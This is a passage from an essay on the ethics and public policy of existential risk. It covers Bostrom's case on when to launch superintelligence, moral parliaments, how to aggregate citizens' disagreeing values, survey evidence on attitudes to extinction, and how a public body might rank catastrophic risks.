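Many readers objected. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics point out that existing people want not only long and healthy lives but also happy children and the continuation of humanity, as Scheffler's thought experiments also suggest. Others say the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and servitude would be as bad as a 1,400-year life would be good. Launching immediately would then be worse than never launching if the chance of servitude were above about 24%.

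Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter, and that this view might be represented by one group in a moral parliament. The group's influence depends on the rule we use to weigh theories. In the example above, launching after 38 years instead of nine reduces the life expectancy of each person now alive by about 345 years, or nearly 3 × 10¹² years for eight billion people. It also raises the probability of a long future by about 15 percentage points. If that future would contain 10¹⁸ years of life, Bostrom's low estimate, the expected gain is about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ years. If a year of life has the same value on both views, a credence of one in 50,000 in the view that future people count equally is enough to favour the longer wait.

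In a parliament, the two groups might make a deal. Bostrom notes that progress in anti-ageing medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, because fewer of them would die while waiting. Delegates for future generations could therefore offer to fund anti-ageing research in return for more time to make AI safe.

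## Whose values should decide what counts as a catastrophe

The imaginary delegates in a moral parliament represent one person's doubts. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction has to deal with citizens who disagree about what makes a future good. Each citizen may be certain of their own view, but all of them have to pay for the policy.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

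Two hypothetical towns of a hundred people are each deciding whether to let machines take over all important decisions permanently. In the doubtful town, every resident has a 50% credence that this would be an existential catastrophe. In the divided town, fifty residents are certain it would be, and fifty are certain it would not. The average credence is 50% in both towns, but everyone in the doubtful town has reason to pay for more research into what makes a future good, while nobody in the divided town expects to learn anything from it.

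Rules such as expected value across theories are meant for people like those in the doubtful town. To apply one in the divided town, we would have to replace credences with the share of residents who hold each view, which measures how common a view is rather than how confident someone should be in it. For example, in a society where 90% of people approve of slavery, a careful person should not have a 90% credence that slavery is right.

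People also owe each other fair treatment, but as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord remarked, nobody can be unfair to a theory. A government that ignored a tenth of its citizens might wrong them even if their views were mistaken. Citizens also have a motive to exaggerate that someone weighing her own doubts doesn't have. If the budget went to whichever group reported the highest stakes, each group would have reason to say that its favourite risk was a billion times worse than the others.

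Combining opinions is difficult even when voters report them honestly. Suppose half the voters give a permanent tyranny a probability of 10% and think the world would lose 10 units of value if it happened, while the other half give it a probability of 2% and a loss of 50. Both halves put the expected loss at 1. Everyone also agrees that a particular pandemic risk has an expected loss of 1.5, so everyone ranks it above the tyranny. But if the government averages the probabilities (6%) and the losses (30) before multiplying them, the tyranny has an expected loss of 1.8 and ranks above the pandemic, contrary to every voter's ranking. A single person who is unsure only about value avoids this problem, because she gives the tyranny the same probability whichever theory of value is true.

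Learning that thoughtful people reject your view should usually make you less sure of it. But agreement does not remove doubt, as the case of Bostrom's genie shows, so we cannot conclude that a future is good just because people chose it, even in a perfectly fair vote.

### Technological maturity as a contested ideal

In *Democratising Risk*, first posted in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that researchers who study existential risk have built one side of this disagreement into their definitions. They say the dominant school, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", defines existential risk by the loss of a very large amount of value and takes its idea of value from utilitarianism, transhumanism (using technology to transform human nature) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). They argue that most people do not hold these values, and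 they think relying on them is philosophically weak for a field that speaks about humanity as a whole. They also think it is undemocratic, because the approach suits elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

Bostrom's paper supports this charge. Bostrom classes any society that never reaches technological maturity as stagnant, and writes that we should judge whether a mature civilisation is flawed mainly by whether it is on course to acquire most of the attainable resources in the cosmos and use them almost optimally. But a monk and a conservationist could each have a clear idea of a good future in which nobody acquires any of those resources.

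Other critics object to what the concept leaves out. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar unnecessarily high, so that a global disaster causing mass suffering does not qualify if humanity can recover. *Existential security* (2023) objects that many researchers treat existential risks as plain facts and define them in ways that do little more than emphasise their scale.

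Bostrom's defenders can answer Cremer and Kemp that his general definition mentions only "desirable" development, so anyone can apply it using their own values. That is a good defence of the general definition, but not of the stagnation class, where Bostrom has already made the value judgement himself.

Defenders can also deny that concern about extinction depends on utilitarianism. Bostrom notes that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences, that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that believers might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his creation. People far outside the techno-utopian school hold views like these. But these views give much less reason to fear a civilization that stops advancing and stays comfortable, since its people could satisfy most of their preferences, preserve what they inherited and worship for a billion years.

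A view can be correct even when most people reject it, as opposition to slavery was when only a small minority held it. The democratic objection still applies, because it concerns who may act on everyone's behalf. A government that taxes people to pursue an unpopular ideal needs a better justification than a philosopher's confidence in it, though the philosopher is free to argue for it.

### What people might favour after deliberation

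Bostrom suggests that people who think policy should follow informed deliberation by everyone with a stake in it should also favour reducing existential risk. He thinks it plausible that most of the world's population would come to support such efforts, even if we leave out people who do not yet exist. Nobody has held such a deliberation, but several studies offer evidence about how it might turn out.

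Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans about extinction, and 78% said it would be bad. On average, they thought reducing the risk deserved somewhat more funding than other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7). Yet they were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better (4.45). Many people therefore seem to want to prevent extinction without fully accepting that additional happy lives make the world better, the assumption that makes Bostrom's figures so large.

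The same researchers then tested the version of Parfit's comparison described at the start, in which nobody dies, 80% of people die or everyone dies. Different groups saw different versions, including one in which zebras died instead of people and one in which people became sterile instead of dying. The table covers only participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, and gives the share of them who thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from 0% to 80%.

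| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
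| People die, and survivors would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw attention away from human deaths. Both made British participants more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but the sterility version had no statistically significant effect in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to give Parfit's answer.

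These results give Bostrom some support, but they come from giving participants a reminder rather than having them deliberate. Participants read that survivors could have a long future, but not that the future might contain vast suffering, or that some philosophers see no loss in happy people never existing. The last version stipulated that the future would be wonderful. The researchers also put the question about the two steps only to people who had ranked extinction last, which excluded 17% of the British participants and 34% of the students in the unprompted version. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people who disagree most with Parfit.

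The right-hand column is relevant to Cremer and Kemp's charge. People who work on existential risk do start out with very different judgements from the public (86% against 23%). The gap narrows to 95% against 77% when everyone imagines a wonderful future, so much of the initial difference may come from what people expect of the future or whether they think about it at all.

Bostrom's claim is about policies, which people can support without finding extinction uniquely bad. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 New Zealanders and found that 66% wanted the government to make specific plans for risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated agency to monitor them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support differed little by political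 orientation, gender or ethnicity, but was higher among people who trusted scientists. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which reports an online survey of 395 Americans, also found that people tended to want their government to give higher priority to preventing extinction. Since nuclear war and pandemics could kill the respondents, this support need not reflect any view about the distant future.

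*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The study measured what mobilises people, which can differ from what they would judge to be worst.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of argument. An audience at Harvard answered the same questions before and after a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, and a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because this wording groups disempowerment with extinction, a successionist might not know how to answer. A change in the answers would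 also mainly reflect changed expectations about AI rather than changed values.

Even people who share an aim may not know how to achieve it. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, and some money could raise either chance by ten percentage points. Spending it on the milder threat gives a 100% × 50% = 50% chance of surviving both, while spending it on the more dangerous one gives 90% × 60% = 54%. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied choices of this kind with 2,072 participants. People responded sensibly to how much good the money would do, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was less likely to survive. A government might therefore do better to ask the public what to aim for than how to divide the budget.

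None of these surveys included a question about whether a contented civilisation that had stopped advancing, or a civilisation of happy machines, would be a catastrophe. The evidence of majority support is fairly good in the cases of extinction and mass death, but there is almost none for the futures on which moral theories disagree most.

The public may not use the term "existential risk" as philosophers do. *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, a paper by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter that was under review in 2022, examines this question. The Legal Priorities Project, the research group behind it, wanted to know how ordinary usage might guide lawmakers. Courts often give undefined words in a statute their ordinary meaning. If most people took "existential risk" to mean only extinction, a law against such risks might not cover a permanent tyranny, even if its drafters had the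 philosophers' broader definition in mind.

### A value framework for New Zealand

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2018) want a government to hold the deliberation that Bostrom only imagines. In a *Policy Quarterly* article also called *Existential Risks*, they object to his assumption that it does not matter when a life occurs. Saying that future lives matter as much as present ones goes much further than saying that they matter, and they think the public should examine that step. They therefore propose that New Zealand agree on how to value future lives before it calculates how much to spend on protecting them.

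One framework has two dimensions: whether people who do not yet exist count, and how heavily to discount later years of life. Someone who counts future people might weight them equally with the living or discount them, while someone who counts only people now alive might weight all their remaining years equally or favour the next few.

Boyd and Wilson see some case for favouring the present. We may praise a woman who spends $100,000 on an operation for her sister, even though the same money could have saved a thousand starving children at $100 each. If obligations weaken with distance between people, perhaps they also weaken with distance in time. But then our obligations to right past wrongs might weaken too, which would be difficult to accept in New Zealand, where claims under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 are still being settled.

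Boyd and Wilson suggest using interviews, citizens' juries, surveys and *hui* (Māori assemblies) to find out what New Zealanders think, and they insist that the process establish Māori views. They also expect people to accept sacrifices more readily after real consultation.

Until that has happened, they suggest that officials apply a moderate discount rate as a compromise between the different views. The compromise still heavily favours the near future, because a rate of 1% a year in practice ignores almost everyone whom Bostrom wants to include. Boyd and Wilson calculate that a stable population of six million would produce about 75 trillion lives over the next billion years, which is roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ years of life. At a 1% discount rate, even an endless future is worth only 100 times its yearly total, or 600 million years of life, which is one ten-millionth of the undiscounted figure.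 A year of life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a year today.

They also recommend assuming a stable population, because counting the benefits of population growth can lead to perverse conclusions. That may be wise, but it settles one of the hardest questions in population ethics before anyone has consulted the public.

A consultation would give the government the authority to act that a divided society needs, but it could not show that the chosen values were correct. It would also exclude most of the people affected, because extinction would end the future of every country, and foreigners and future generations cannot sit on a New Zealand jury.

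### Three ways for a public body to proceed

Boyd and Wilson (2021) later argued that a public body responsible for such risks should be apolitical, transparent and accountable, among other things. Officials would struggle to stay apolitical while deciding which futures would be bad. They could avoid the question with a narrow descriptive definition of catastrophe, publish rankings of the risks under several theories, or act only where the theories agree. The foundation's three programmes, against extinction, permanent tyranny and vast suffering, show how these approaches differ.

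With a narrow definition, the body would deal only with extinction or mass death. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recommends defining existential risk as primarily the risk of extinction, because current debates about AI mostly concern extinction. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Risk* also covers disasters that kill a large part of the world's population and leave survivors unable to rebuild to current living standards. Like any descriptive definition, a narrow one has the great advantage that people with opposed values can all apply it. The New Zealand survey suggests that they would also broadly support the body's work.

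But officials still make a value judgement when they choose which deaths and living standards to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges a similar judgement when it classifies human extinction as existential on the assumption that extinction would also end humanity's relevant prospects, though successors might continue them. A narrow definition also supports only the foundation's extinction programme, and it can increase the other dangers. For example, if a world government would remove the last 1% of extinction risk by permanently ending political freedom, a body that counts only deaths would record a gain and no loss.

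Publishing several rankings makes such losses visible. The foundation's extinction programme comes first on the total view, the tyranny programme on the person-affecting view and the suffering programme on the suffering-focused view. Readers could also see that the tyranny programme never comes last. The body could treat forecasts the same way. For AI, it might report one probability that humanity permanently loses power, then separate probabilities of catastrophe by the standards of people who share Carlsmith's values and by those of committed successionists. Readers could then separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values.

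This approach is the most transparent, but somebody still has to choose a programme. A minister could pick whichever ranking suited a decision they had already made. Officials would also have to decide which theories to include and how each one scores the options. Many citizens would not find their own views in any of the columns.

Acting only where theories agree would prevent the body from spending people's money on things their own moral views condemn. It also protects against error, since a policy that is good on every theory considered is still good if the most popular theory turns out to be wrong. People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. Someone who gives future generations no weight can support preventing pandemics because it saves people alive today.

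The drawback is that any single theory can block a programme. In the foundation's table, the programmes against tyranny and suffering score above zero on all three views, but the extinction programme fails because it scores −50 on the suffering-focused view. The body would then refuse to fund the programme with the clearest public support because of a theory that few citizens hold. It could leave that theory off the list, but then whoever writes the list effectively makes the decision. The rule also does not settle which of the two remaining programmes should get the money, since one scores higher on the suffering-focused view and the other scores higher on the remaining two views.

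A body could combine these approaches. It could act at once on threats that would kill large numbers of living people, where a narrow definition and public support are enough to justify action. For measures against a permanent regime or an irreversible settlement of space, it could publish the rival rankings and leave the choice to an elected parliament. Some emergency powers would themselves risk creating a permanent regime, so they would also need the parliament's approval. The people with most at stake would still have no vote, and the parliament would have to decide how much weight to give them.
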